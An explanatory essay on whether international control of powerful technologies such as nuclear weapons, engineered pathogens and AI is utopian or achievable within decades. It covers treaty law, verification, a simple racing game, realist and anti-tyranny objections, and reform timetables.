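# Is Global Governance of Powerful Technologies Utopian, or Feasible Within Decades?

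## What would it mean to govern a technology globally?

Global governance is the set of rules, bodies and procedures by which states and others manage a shared problem without a common government over them. It already exists for civil aviation, the ozone layer and chemical weapons. World government, by contrast, would be a single political authority above all states, with the power to make and enforce laws for them. Nobody has ever built one, though the idea is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces it from Dante, who wanted a universal monarch, to modern advocates, who mostly want gradual steps towards a federation.

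The distinction matters for powerful technologies, meaning those that could cause harm on a national or global scale through use, misuse or accident. Nuclear fission is the standard example, and others include toxic chemicals, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many specialists regard strong international control of such technologies as a distant ideal, close to world government. Others reply that much of it already exists in little-noticed inspectorates and treaties, and that governments could add more within decades.

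### Governance without a government

*Global governance* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2019) distinguishes governance from government, which people conflate in everyday speech. Governance means setting up and running rules that let people or states coordinate, while a government is an organisation that administers and enforces such rules. A country has both. The world has no government, but states manage ozone depletion, financial crises and bans on certain weapons through rules they have agreed among themselves. Since the 1990s, "global governance" has also named a political programme for reforming international institutions, so people can correctly use the term for either an everyday fact or a dream.

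Scholars disagree about how much the rules accomplish. Realists, who put power first, hold that the main fact of international life is the absence of a sovereign. They think that any order comes from states balancing against one another or from one state dominating the rest, and that institutions have little effect of their own. If every member obeys a treaty, a realist will suspect that they would have behaved the same way without it. Institutionalists also put states at the centre, but they think institutions change what states can achieve by supplying information, defining what counts as cheating and making promises more credible.

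Most real arrangements are what political scientists call regime complexes, sets of overlapping bodies and agreements on one subject with no single authority above them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of climate change, where UN treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and a coalition of cities all play a part. A few international bodies have supranational authority, which means their decisions bind member states even when some of them object. The UN Security Council can make such decisions in matters of peace and security, but it is still far from a world government, because it has no army of its own and depends on its members to carry out its decisions.

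### How a treaty comes into force

States bind themselves mainly through treaties, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for making them. Negotiators settle a text and adopt it, either by the consent of everyone taking part or, at an international conference, by a vote of two-thirds of the states present. The treaty then opens for signature. Signing most large treaties does not yet bind a state to the terms, but it does oblige the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The government then gets whatever approval its constitution requires and consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. A state that never signed can often accede instead, with the same legal effect. If the treaty allows it, some states join with a reservation, which excludes or changes particular provisions for them alone.

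A treaty binds its parties from the date it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. A state party is a state that has formally accepted the treaty. A state that stays out is not bound by the treaty's rules, except any that have also become customary law. This is a problem for governing a dangerous technology, because the states that have most of the technology are as free to decline as any other.

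The High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life beyond national waters, shows how long a global agreement can take. According to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025), governments talked for nearly two decades before they adopted the text on 19 June 2023. The treaty then needed 60 ratifications, the first of which came from Palau in January 2024 and the last on 19 September 2025. It took effect 120 days later, on 17 January 2026, about two and a half years after it was adopted.

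A more demanding entry clause can hold up a treaty indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. CTBTO (2026), the body that prepares for its entry into force, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, Russia, China and India. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, the United States signed on the first day but the Senate refused its consent in 1999, and Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to mirror the American position.

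The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, is already operating. It has nearly 300 staff, an annual budget of about $130 million and a network of sensors that detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles. Over 90 percent of the treaty's 337 facilities are running. States have tested on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before, and only North Korea has tested this century. The CTBTO credits the treaty with this decline, but other causes must have contributed, since the United States had already renounced full-scale testing in 1992.

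Much of what governments announce is not a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations, not taking on duties. But a declaration is still a treaty if the parties meant to create binding obligations, as Britain and China did in their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong.

### The ladder of control

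Proposals for controlling a technology differ mainly in how much they ask states to give up. Five levels cover nearly all of them.

| Level | What states accept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared norms | Principles without legal force | UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted in 2021 |
| 2. Binding rules | Legal duties, with each state reporting on itself | The Biological Weapons Convention |
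| 3. Inspected rules | Legal duties, with outside inspectors checking | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 4. International operation or licensing | A common body that licenses, owns or runs the technology | The Atomic Development Authority, a plan of 1946 that failed |
| 5. World government | One authority with a monopoly of force | None |

Level three depends on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Nuclear verification takes the form of safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors have no part in enforcement, which is what other states do to a party that breaks the rules, from cutting off trade to sanctions or force. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes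 similar safeguards for AI chips, acknowledges that the nuclear regime struggled to enforce its rules against North Korea but still describes it as the most successful model available.

Fewer agreements reach level three than one might expect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements across more than fifty years. It finds two major non-nuclear arms control agreements with such requirements since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the now abandoned Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

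Examples of level four are even rarer. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) name the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority as examples of organisations that hold dangerous technology. They also list what international bodies might do about AI, none of which requires level five. The list ranges from research and expert consensus, through safety standards and compliance monitoring, to control over inputs such as computing power.

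A higher level of governance is not always more effective. Nearly every state has kept to the test ban even though the treaty's on-site inspections are still unavailable, and a treaty with inspections can fail if a party expels the inspectors. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, similarly notes that informal norms are less precise and harder to enforce than law, but that states do adopt them. It also notes that American policy has been moving away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements, so most new activity may happen at the lower levels.

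### Why some technologies are easier to control

When a weapon depends on a scarce material, inspectors can count that material. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised plants that few states possess. Biological weapons are harder to track this way because organisms multiply, and a laboratory that makes vaccines may hold much of the equipment that a weapons programme would use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the lack of formal verification for biological weapons to the mix of governments and private firms involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the field's dual-use character, meaning that the same materials, equipment or knowledge can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

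Governing a technology depends on the number of states involved and their motives, as well as on materials. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), arms control is more likely to succeed when there is a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, when states can check on one another, and when few states need to agree. Governments will give up a weapon that disgusts their publics and wins few battles much more readily than one they think guarantees their survival.

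Civilian benefits also make a technology harder to govern, because a state that would gladly limit its rival's weapons does not want to limit a valuable industry. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. But in some fields an outsider can easily tell military use from civilian use, and in others the two look alike. Some technologies are also confined to a few dedicated plants, while others are used throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

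Both differences affect how much of the host's secret information an inspection exposes. If a weapons plant looks just like a civilian one, inspectors have to examine it closely to tell which it is. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection reveals many other things that the host wants to keep secret. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is a primary cause of failure in arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which takes up their argument, concludes that control is most likely to succeed for a technology whose military uses are both distinguishable and separate from its civilian ones.

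AI in general does badly on that test. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares it with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons along eight dimensions and ranks it worst on every one. The paper classes AI as unobservable because it is software, but that is too sweeping, since software runs on hardware. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a handful of countries produce advanced chips and AI systems, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes registering and tracing the chips much as inspectors account for uranium.

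Such an advantage can also shrink. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later, and many more actors could train it.

### Four meanings of "utopian"

People who call global control utopian may mean that it is impossible, too slow to arrive, ineffective, or undesirable. Someone can hold any one of these views without the others.

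Rousseau did roughly that. In the eighteenth century the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent federation of European princes, and Rousseau thought that if it existed for a single day it would last forever. But he also thought the princes would never agree to it, so only a revolution could bring it about, and the revolution might do more harm than the federation would ever prevent. Kant worried about world government itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two complaints in his work, that a single world power would become a despotism, which makes it undesirable, and that its laws would weaken as its territory grew, which makes it ineffective.

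The most common complaint about global governance of AI is that it is too slow. The Carnegie Endowment calls treaty-making painstaking and expects it to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Ho and colleagues doubt that an international body could easily set standards fast enough to keep up with the technology, though neither they nor Carnegie denies that states can cooperate.

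The four claims also need different evidence. One working inspectorate shows that inspection is possible, at least for similar technologies, but it is weak evidence that another could be set up in time. Judging speed requires dates showing how long earlier inspectorates took to set up. Judging effectiveness requires comparing what states did with what they would have done without the agreement, which is much harder to establish. Inspection records can't settle whether a strong international body is desirable, because that depends on whether one fears the technology or the body more.

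A fair amount of the disagreement disappears once people name the level they mean. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving elsewhere, and that it might turn totalitarian. These objections apply to level five, so a supporter of chemical weapons inspections can accept all of them. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, argues that a world state may be more plausible and desirable than people think, but the case for inspections does not depend on his argument.

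When Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI called in 2023 for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", they were asking for roughly level three. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the search for a single institution of that kind has faded. It expects progress to start at level one, with some commitments perhaps becoming binding law later. That view is optimistic or sceptical about global governance depending on which level is meant.

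But some of the disagreement is real, and most of that concerns levels three and four. These would require rival powers to let inspectors look closely at a technology they all value, or to hand part of it to a common body. People who understand the proposal disagree about whether rival powers would ever do this.

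## Why do many experts call it utopian?

Sceptics about strong international control make four main arguments. Rival states will not hold back, because each fears falling behind. States could not tell whether others were cheating. The governments that now hold power would have to agree to give it up. And an authority strong enough to control everyone might become a tyranny that nobody could escape.

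Most of these arguments predate AI, and some predate the atomic bomb. But world government was a respectable cause in the United States for a few years in the 1940s, and sceptics have dominated the debate since that cause collapsed.

### How world government lost its standing

In his 2009 article "What Happened to the Idea of World Government", the political scientist Thomas Weiss wondered how an idea so central to American public debate in the 1930s and 1940s had given way to "global governance" (recounted in Albert, Harste and colleagues, 2012, *Introduction* to a journal issue on world states).

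World government had serious backers. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, names Albert Einstein, the president of the University of Chicago and the columnist Dorothy Thompson among those who wanted a world state immediately after Hiroshima. They thought only a world state could prevent a third world war fought with atomic bombs. As late as 1950, *Reader's Digest* serialised a book by the campaigner Emery Reves, and a Senate subcommittee was considering motions in favour of world federalism.

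By then the cause was already losing. A plan for international control of atomic energy had failed in 1946, and the United States and the Soviet Union both built nuclear arsenals. Neither would trust its safety to a world government while the other had the bomb or might soon get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Soviet leaders also condemned Western proposals as attempts to impose American capitalism on the world. People still debated the campaigners' constitutional questions at the start of 1955, but Lovin notes in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* that they could now do so in realist terms, by asking what the answers contributed to American prestige.

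Some of the best-known sceptics thought the campaigners were right about the danger. The realist Hans Morgenthau argued for a world state in his classic textbook while calling it "unattainable" in his time. Around 1960, he and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. Neither could say how to get one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it. So the idea lost its standing mainly because it looked unachievable, though few people had shown that the world would be safe without it.

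Since the Cold War ended, scholars have mostly written about global governance instead of world government. Weiss regretted the change. He called the existing voluntary bodies and networks "so obviously inadequate" that people had to ask whether the world needed institutions with some supranational powers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's review of the field, many present-day theorists of international relations seem to reject world government as infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. This is only a rough indication of how common the dismissal is, because a literature review can't provide a percentage, and another edition of the entry also reports an "intellectual resurgence" of the idea. More importantly, the finding concerns only world government, the top level of the ladder of control. Some sceptics about a world state still support global governance. Richard Falk,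 for example, rejects world government but wants to reform the United Nations, and Anne-Marie Slaughter rejects a global parliament but wants stronger networks of national officials.

### Rivalry and the fear of falling behind

A state that falls behind a rival has no higher authority to turn to if the rival attacks. Realists who follow Kenneth Waltz therefore expect a state to ask who gains more from any bargain, since a partner that gains more may use the advantage against it later. John Mearsheimer, a later realist, goes further and expects great powers to look for chances to gain an advantage over one another, because they can never be sure of each other's intentions.

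Niebuhr, who published the essay "The Illusion of World Government" in 1949, traced the problem to human nature. In *World Community and World Government*, reprinted in 2021, he argues that people behave even more selfishly in groups than as individuals. On that view, replacing bad leaders with good ones would not help much.

A simple game makes the rivalry argument precise. Two states each choose whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. The numbers are illustrative and show what the first state gets.

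| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| First state races | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to race to develop a powerful technology or hold back, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 1, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither state is aggressive or foolish, and telling them that they would both be better off holding back doesn't change their incentives.

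Inspection can change these payoffs. Suppose the two states agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *p*. If they catch it, the other side resumes the race and the cheating state gets 1. If they miss it, the cheating state gets 4. On average, cheating yields 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is 4 − 3*p*. Holding back yields 3, so it is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/3. The agreement would therefore hold even if inspectors missed just under two-thirds of all cheating.

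But suppose that winning alone is worth 10. The expected payoff from cheating is then 10 − 9*p*, so *p* must exceed 7/9, or about 78 percent. In general, if winning is worth *W*, then *p* must exceed (*W* − 3)/(*W* − 1), which approaches 1 as *W* grows. A government that expects a technology to bring lasting dominance will put *W* very high. Changing other assumptions also shifts the threshold substantially.

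| What the two states believe | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Winning alone is worth 4 | 33% |
| Winning alone is worth 10 | 78% |
| Winning alone is worth 100 | 98% |
| Winning is worth 4, and each point for the rival counts as half a point lost | 71% |
| Winning is worth 4, and each point for the rival counts as a full point lost | 100% |
| Winning is worth 10, but a mutual race is worth −10 to each side | 35% |
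| Winning is worth 4, and inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in four | 50% |

The fourth and fifth rows express the realist worry about relative loss. A state that minds its rival's gains as much as it values its own sees no difference between 3 each and 1 each. It has nothing to lose by cheating, so only certain detection would stop it. The sixth row is the best news for supporters of a treaty. If both governments think the race itself could end in disaster, the threat to resume it becomes a strong deterrent, and fairly weak inspection is enough. (The row assumes that being left behind is slightly worse still. Otherwise the other side would not carry out the threat.)

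The model leaves out the repeated dealings between real states, which favour restraint because a cheat risks losing many years of benefits. On the other hand, it assumes that inspectors catch a cheat before it has won. If they catch it afterwards, it is too late for the other side to catch up by resuming the race. The model also has only two players. If ten states each have an independent 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all ten do is only about 60 percent. And it treats each state as having one set of values, when its generals, companies and finance ministers may want different things. Nobody has measured the payoffs either, so the game can't be used to predict whether a given treaty would hold. It is more useful for identifying the sources of disagreement, much of which is about how much each side values winning and fears the race.

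The best reply to the realists takes up that last point and responds to Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that individuals need a sovereign to protect them, but that states have much less need of one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought states could protect their subjects' working lives even while quarrelling with one another. The political scientist Daniel Deudney answered in the 1990s that nuclear weapons had removed this difference. In his view, a state that cannot protect its people from a missile is as exposed as an individual in Hobbes's state of nature, and has the same reason to accept common restraints.

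The Cold War offers evidence against both sides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), points out that the superpowers accepted that they might annihilate each other, and that by disarming they could have cut the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars. After decades of effort they had managed only limited disarmament. But a shared fear of disaster led two bitter rivals to disarm even that much with no authority above them, which realists who think that states care only about relative gains have to explain.

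### Cheating that nobody can see

Even governments that want an agreement will hesitate if they can't tell whether the others are keeping it. How serious this problem is depends on what inspectors have to look for, and Bostrom has a thought experiment about the extreme case.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make an atomic bomb without uranium or plutonium, such as sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If a government suddenly closed every physics department to stop the research, clever people would try to guess why. It could also ban the materials, but broken glass would lie around for years and some people would hide their batteries. Inspecting only government plants would catch almost nobody, so the authorities would need networks of informants, frequent raids on homes and constant digital monitoring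 to enforce the ban.

For a technology like that, the argument from cheating is close to decisive. For other technologies, it proves less than people often think. In the game, an agreement can survive a fair amount of undetected cheating, and inspectors can combine several methods. Three independent methods that each catch 40 percent of cheating would together catch about 78 percent, which is just enough for the case where winning is worth 10. The network that monitors the nuclear test ban combines methods in this way. But the methods may not be independent, since a state that hides a programme well from one may well have hidden it from the others too.

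States can also make secret cheating less rewarding. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep some nuclear weapons after everyone else had disarmed, as a buffer against any state that rebuilt its arsenal. In the game, this would bring the value of winning down from 10 towards 4, so inspections could deter cheating even if they missed more of it. But states would have to trust whoever held the remaining weapons.

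### No route from here to there

Rousseau expected Europe's princes to refuse a federation that would have benefited them, and remarked that "to be sane in a world of madmen is itself a kind of madness". Modern sceptics see the same difficulty, because any strong international authority has to take some power away from somebody, and the great powers, whose consent it needs, have the most to lose. Alexander Wendt, who thinks that a world state is inevitable, concedes that powerful, privileged states may resist it most.

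Niebuhr had a deeper objection, which would apply even if the great powers agreed. He thought governments depend on an existing sense of community, which they can improve but not create. The people he called "our modern Utopians" expected a constitution to produce the trust it needs in order to work. He accepted that the beginnings of an international community existed and wanted to extend them. But he thought a world government set up before that community was strong enough would have to hold itself together by authoritarian means.

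The suggested shortcuts to global governance are mostly frightening. The American writer James Burnham argued that a world state could arise only through conquest. Bertrand Russell, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, once argued that the way to get a world government was to wage war on the Soviet Union. Weiss has wondered whether it might take a new conflict to make global governance effective, according to the headline of KGOU's *Political Scientist Thomas Weiss Wonders If New Conflict Would Make Global Governance* (2016). Bostrom observes that a single dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would, in theory, meet the need he identifies, but few other states would see that as a solution.

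Defenders of the idea reply with historical examples. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* points out that every large state grew out of smaller groups that held different beliefs and had often been at war. Seventy years before the essay appeared, anyone who predicted an economic and political union of France and Germany would have seemed mad. Deudney argues that smaller political units have always merged once technology made the violence between them unbearable. Wendt adds that the great powers' position will weaken as smaller actors, such as al-Qaeda and North Korea, gain the means to do serious harm.

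Political units have merged into larger ones before, which counters the claim that there is no route to global governance. But many of these mergers were conquests, and they happened over centuries, so they offer little evidence that global governance is feasible within decades. The European Union is a better precedent because its members joined peacefully and gave up powers gradually. But they kept control of security and defence, which are the areas where states would have to give up power to govern a dangerous technology.

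Bostrom himself worries that global controls could take too long to set up. Negotiators have to explain why an arrangement is necessary, agree on its details and put it in place. A few holdouts can delay all this for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready, another may have changed its mind. Meanwhile, there could be very little time between when everyone can see a danger and when controls must be in place. He thinks controls could even be needed before most people believe in the danger.

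Less ambitious plans are easier to achieve. A great power would give up much less to an inspectorate than to a world government, and an agreement among a few states doesn't need every state's consent. Ilya Somin, who opposes world government in his Cato Institute essay, says that the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases and could cut them sharply by agreeing among themselves. He also praises the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a voluntary agreement that worked.

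### A tyranny nobody could leave

The first three arguments suggest that strong global control will not happen, and the fourth is that it would be undesirable. Kant warned of "the graveyard of freedom", and two centuries later the American philosopher John Rawls agreed with him that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars. Waltz expected it to pursue its own interests as an organisation, as national governments do, at the expense of everybody else's freedom. Michael Walzer, another American philosopher, feared that it would threaten ways of life, because some cultures and religions survive only by keeping some distance from the rest of the world.

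Somin adds that people under a world government, besides being unable to move elsewhere, could not look abroad for an example of something better. There would also be no foreign army to remove a bad regime, as the Allies removed the Nazis. Somin also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that new technology could make a global totalitarian state last even longer by extending its rulers' lives and screening their successors for loyalty.

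Somin illustrates how the danger builds up by imagining a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. He puts the chance of dictatorship over a century at 37 percent, but that is the approximate chance of avoiding it (0.99 to the power of 100). The chance of dictatorship is about 63 percent, which makes his argument stronger. The 1 percent is an assumption, though, and he guesses that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below half.

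Somin extends the worry to strong forms of global governance short of a world state, because a powerful and centralised enough institution may amount to one. Supporters of inspections therefore can't ignore him completely. But he doesn't object to the World Trade Organization, which limits its members only modestly. His argument also gets weaker as an institution's job gets narrower, since a body that only inspects chemical stocks, for example, has no army and no power over anyone's religion.

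Anyone who fears tyranny still has to compare it with the danger that the authority would prevent. Bostrom's paper is the best-known attempt to describe that danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 percent in global economic output lasting over a decade.

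What Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition" would have to change. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

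Different black balls would need different remedies. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home, governments would need nearly perfect policing of individuals. If a new weapon gave a large advantage to whichever state struck first, the world would need an effective way to restrain states, and surveillance of citizens would do little to help. Some cases would need both kinds of control. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its laboratories and its people would endanger all the others.

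Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also sets out the case against his own remedies. Surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, people might never be free to show that another system worked better. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks overall. Critics sometimes overlook these reservations. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats his plan as a supposed cure for every such danger, and a commenter there replied that Bostrom discusses the drawbacks himself.

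The most interesting reply from defenders of a world state is Deudney's. Governments often use foreign enemies to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so Deudney thinks it could stay small, federal and liberal. But rulers also find enemies at home. A world government could point to separatists, or to the dangerous technology it was set up to control. If people could make bombs at home, as Bostrom imagines, it could easily justify watching everyone.

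Other defenders want to divide the power. Wendt's world state would need a way to make binding decisions about the use of force, but it could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone, and even let countries keep their armies. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes layers of authority, each with the final say on only some matters. Somin doubts that such limits would last, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in a crisis. This is reasonable evidence that power tends to become more centralised, but weaker evidence that centralisation ends in tyranny, since all three countries are still free.

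### What specialists say about an AI treaty

In the debate about AI, experts who call global governance utopian rely mainly on the rivalry argument. Adam Thierer made it early and forcefully in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Thierer calls control by a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He considers bans and pauses futile because many countries would never give up a capability that their adversaries were developing. He also worries that sweeping controls could create new dangers by causing hostility between nations or blocking inventions that would have made people safer.

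Thierer supports some international cooperation. He wants governments, companies and professional bodies to keep talking, and he expects much of the governance to come from informal rules, which are among the weakest forms of control. His study also starts from the view that people should generally be free to develop AI without asking permission, so he might object even to a treaty that everyone obeyed.

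By the autumn of 2026 the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but specialists still doubted that the two countries would agree to anything bigger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, according to VOA. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which means both governments still think they could win the race.

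The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in November 2026, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But Chan also thinks President Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan and McGuire are both right, the prospects for an agreement depend partly on how close the race looks. A clear lead might make the leader more willing to talk while giving the other side more reason to hurry.

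Neither says such a treaty is impossible. McGuire was describing the relationship as it stood that autumn, and he thinks talks could still build confidence and help each government understand the risks. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chan's forecast has no date, and the foreseeable future in US-China relations may be only a few years.

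## Who thinks it can be done, and by when?

Most defenders of strong global governance do not expect a world government within decades. Those who give a date usually put it a century or two away, and a projection from 5,000 years of political history puts it around the year 4000. Some defenders do hope to see new treaties, a few with inspections, and a reformed United Nations within decades.

### Small changes that add up

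The historian Bess (2022) gives the most detailed timetable in *Planet in Peril*, which covers the dangers of climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. He thinks past efforts to control them fell short mainly because each country was looking after itself. He complains that experts tend to dismiss a strong framework for global cooperation as a "utopian fantasy", perhaps achievable in a thousand years.

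Bess replies that ideas of what is possible change from one generation to the next. Equality for women seemed utopian in 1850 and later became the legal norm, and Western Europe went from the aftermath of a world war to a partial union in about four decades. He compares small reforms to compound interest because their effects look trivial at first but become large if people keep at it.

His programme has three stages. In the first, lasting 10 to 20 years, governments would rely on ordinary diplomacy, because he considers today's United Nations too weak. They would agree a pact on biological weapons and synthetic biology, with inspections, and a treaty on AI and cyberwarfare. Another treaty would restrain the arms race in the oceans and outer space. The United States would create an Office for Emerging Biotechnology and press other countries to do the same, so that national regulators could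 work as a network. The Security Council would gain members and restrict the use of the veto.

The second stage, around 2100, is a much stronger United Nations. The third is a global federal government by the middle of the 22nd century. It would handle only global matters such as military security, climate change and dangerous technologies, and national governments would still do most of the governing. To guard against tyranny, he wants several people to share executive power and a large majority to approve any major action.

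Bess calls these dates speculative and says he chose 2150 to convey how slow the process is likely to be. He also devotes a chapter to the opposite future, in which China, the United States and Russia keep competing for dominance and large coalitions rarely form. He thinks the world could well reach 2150 with roughly the institutions it has now.

The historical examples show that people are bad at judging what their grandchildren will find normal, but they are all reforms that succeeded. The world government movement of the 1940s also had committed supporters and a sense of urgency, and it collapsed. Institutions also don't grow as steadily as compound interest, because governments can reverse their commitments, as Russia did when it withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty.

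A lot depends on his claim that each increase in cooperation brings some benefit, so even a partial system is worth having. This is true of climate change, where every tonne of carbon dioxide a country doesn't emit helps a little. It is less true of engineered pandemics, where a single holdout can endanger everyone.

The schedule also looks slow for AI. In 2022 Bess expected job losses to be about the worst harm from AI over the next decade or two, and thought the serious problem of control was three to five decades away. Four years later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. If the danger comes earlier than Bess assumed, the treaties in his first stage will have to deal with it.

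Some of that first stage is an old idea. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) told an audience of catastrophic-risk researchers that they worried too much about the dangers of government and too little about the dangers of not having enough of it. He had believed in world government since 1978, but he set no date for it and spent most of the talk on more modest measures.

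Hughes's main complaint was that existing agreements had no enforcement. After China tried to conceal an outbreak of SARS, the World Health Organization wanted every country to report outbreaks within 24 hours, but it could do nothing to a country that didn't. Hughes thought synthetic biology needed more than this, because someone could make a dangerous pathogen in a single room. He wanted licences for people who use DNA printers, location tracking for the printers, and an international police force to pursue offenders. These proposals combine levels three and four on the ladder of control.

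Hughes also thought the money could be found. The United States owed the United Nations about $2 billion, roughly 0.2 percent of what it had just spent on rescuing the economy. He thought a small tax on currency trading could provide a steady income, though the United Nations still has no such tax. He hoped the financial crisis would create an opening within a couple of years.

### The case against waiting

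Other reformers want roughly what Bess wants but think his method would take too long. In *Some Immediate Steps Forward*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) argue that marginal improvements have not fixed the United Nations, whose Charter has hardly changed since 1945, and that growing risks leave no time for gradual reform. They expect political systems to change as some natural systems do, in short bursts of upheaval between long stable periods.

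They describe three possible futures. Governments might see the coming crises and rewrite the Charter in time. They might do too little, too late, until something fails. Or they might rebuild after a world war or a climate disaster, when they would have less money and far more urgent things to do.

Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can already call a conference to review the Charter, so no single permanent member can veto the meeting. The compromise of 1945 envisaged a conference within ten years, but it never happened. The permanent members could still block the outcome by refusing to ratify it. In that case, Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose that the majority start a new organisation and invite everyone else to join later, much as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations.

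They cite the 1997 landmine ban, the International Criminal Court and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons as evidence that reform can start without the great powers. These are good precedents for agreements that are useful even when the strongest states stay out, but much weaker ones for controlling a technology that those states possess. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, and no warhead has gone out of service because of it.

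Lopez-Claros and colleagues thought governments could realistically hold a world conference on global institutions in 2025, the United Nations' 80th anniversary. An earlier commission had suggested 2020, the 75th. No such conference took place in either year. These are among the few dates in the debate that have already passed, though missing them doesn't show that the plan is impossible.

They also propose steps that don't require rewriting the Charter. One is a World Parliamentary Assembly, which would only advise the General Assembly at first. Another follows the European Union's method of starting with a single subject. Governments would agree a binding limit on greenhouse gas concentrations, create the means to enforce it, and then use the trust gained to tackle other risks. So in practice the three also propose a gradual route, though they want to move much faster than Bess does.

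### Wendt's argument from recognition

Wendt (2003) makes a bolder claim than any of these reformers. *Why a World State is Inevitable* argues that the international system is developing towards a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Wendt guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, but he puts a question mark after the 200 and says that his argument doesn't depend on the guess.

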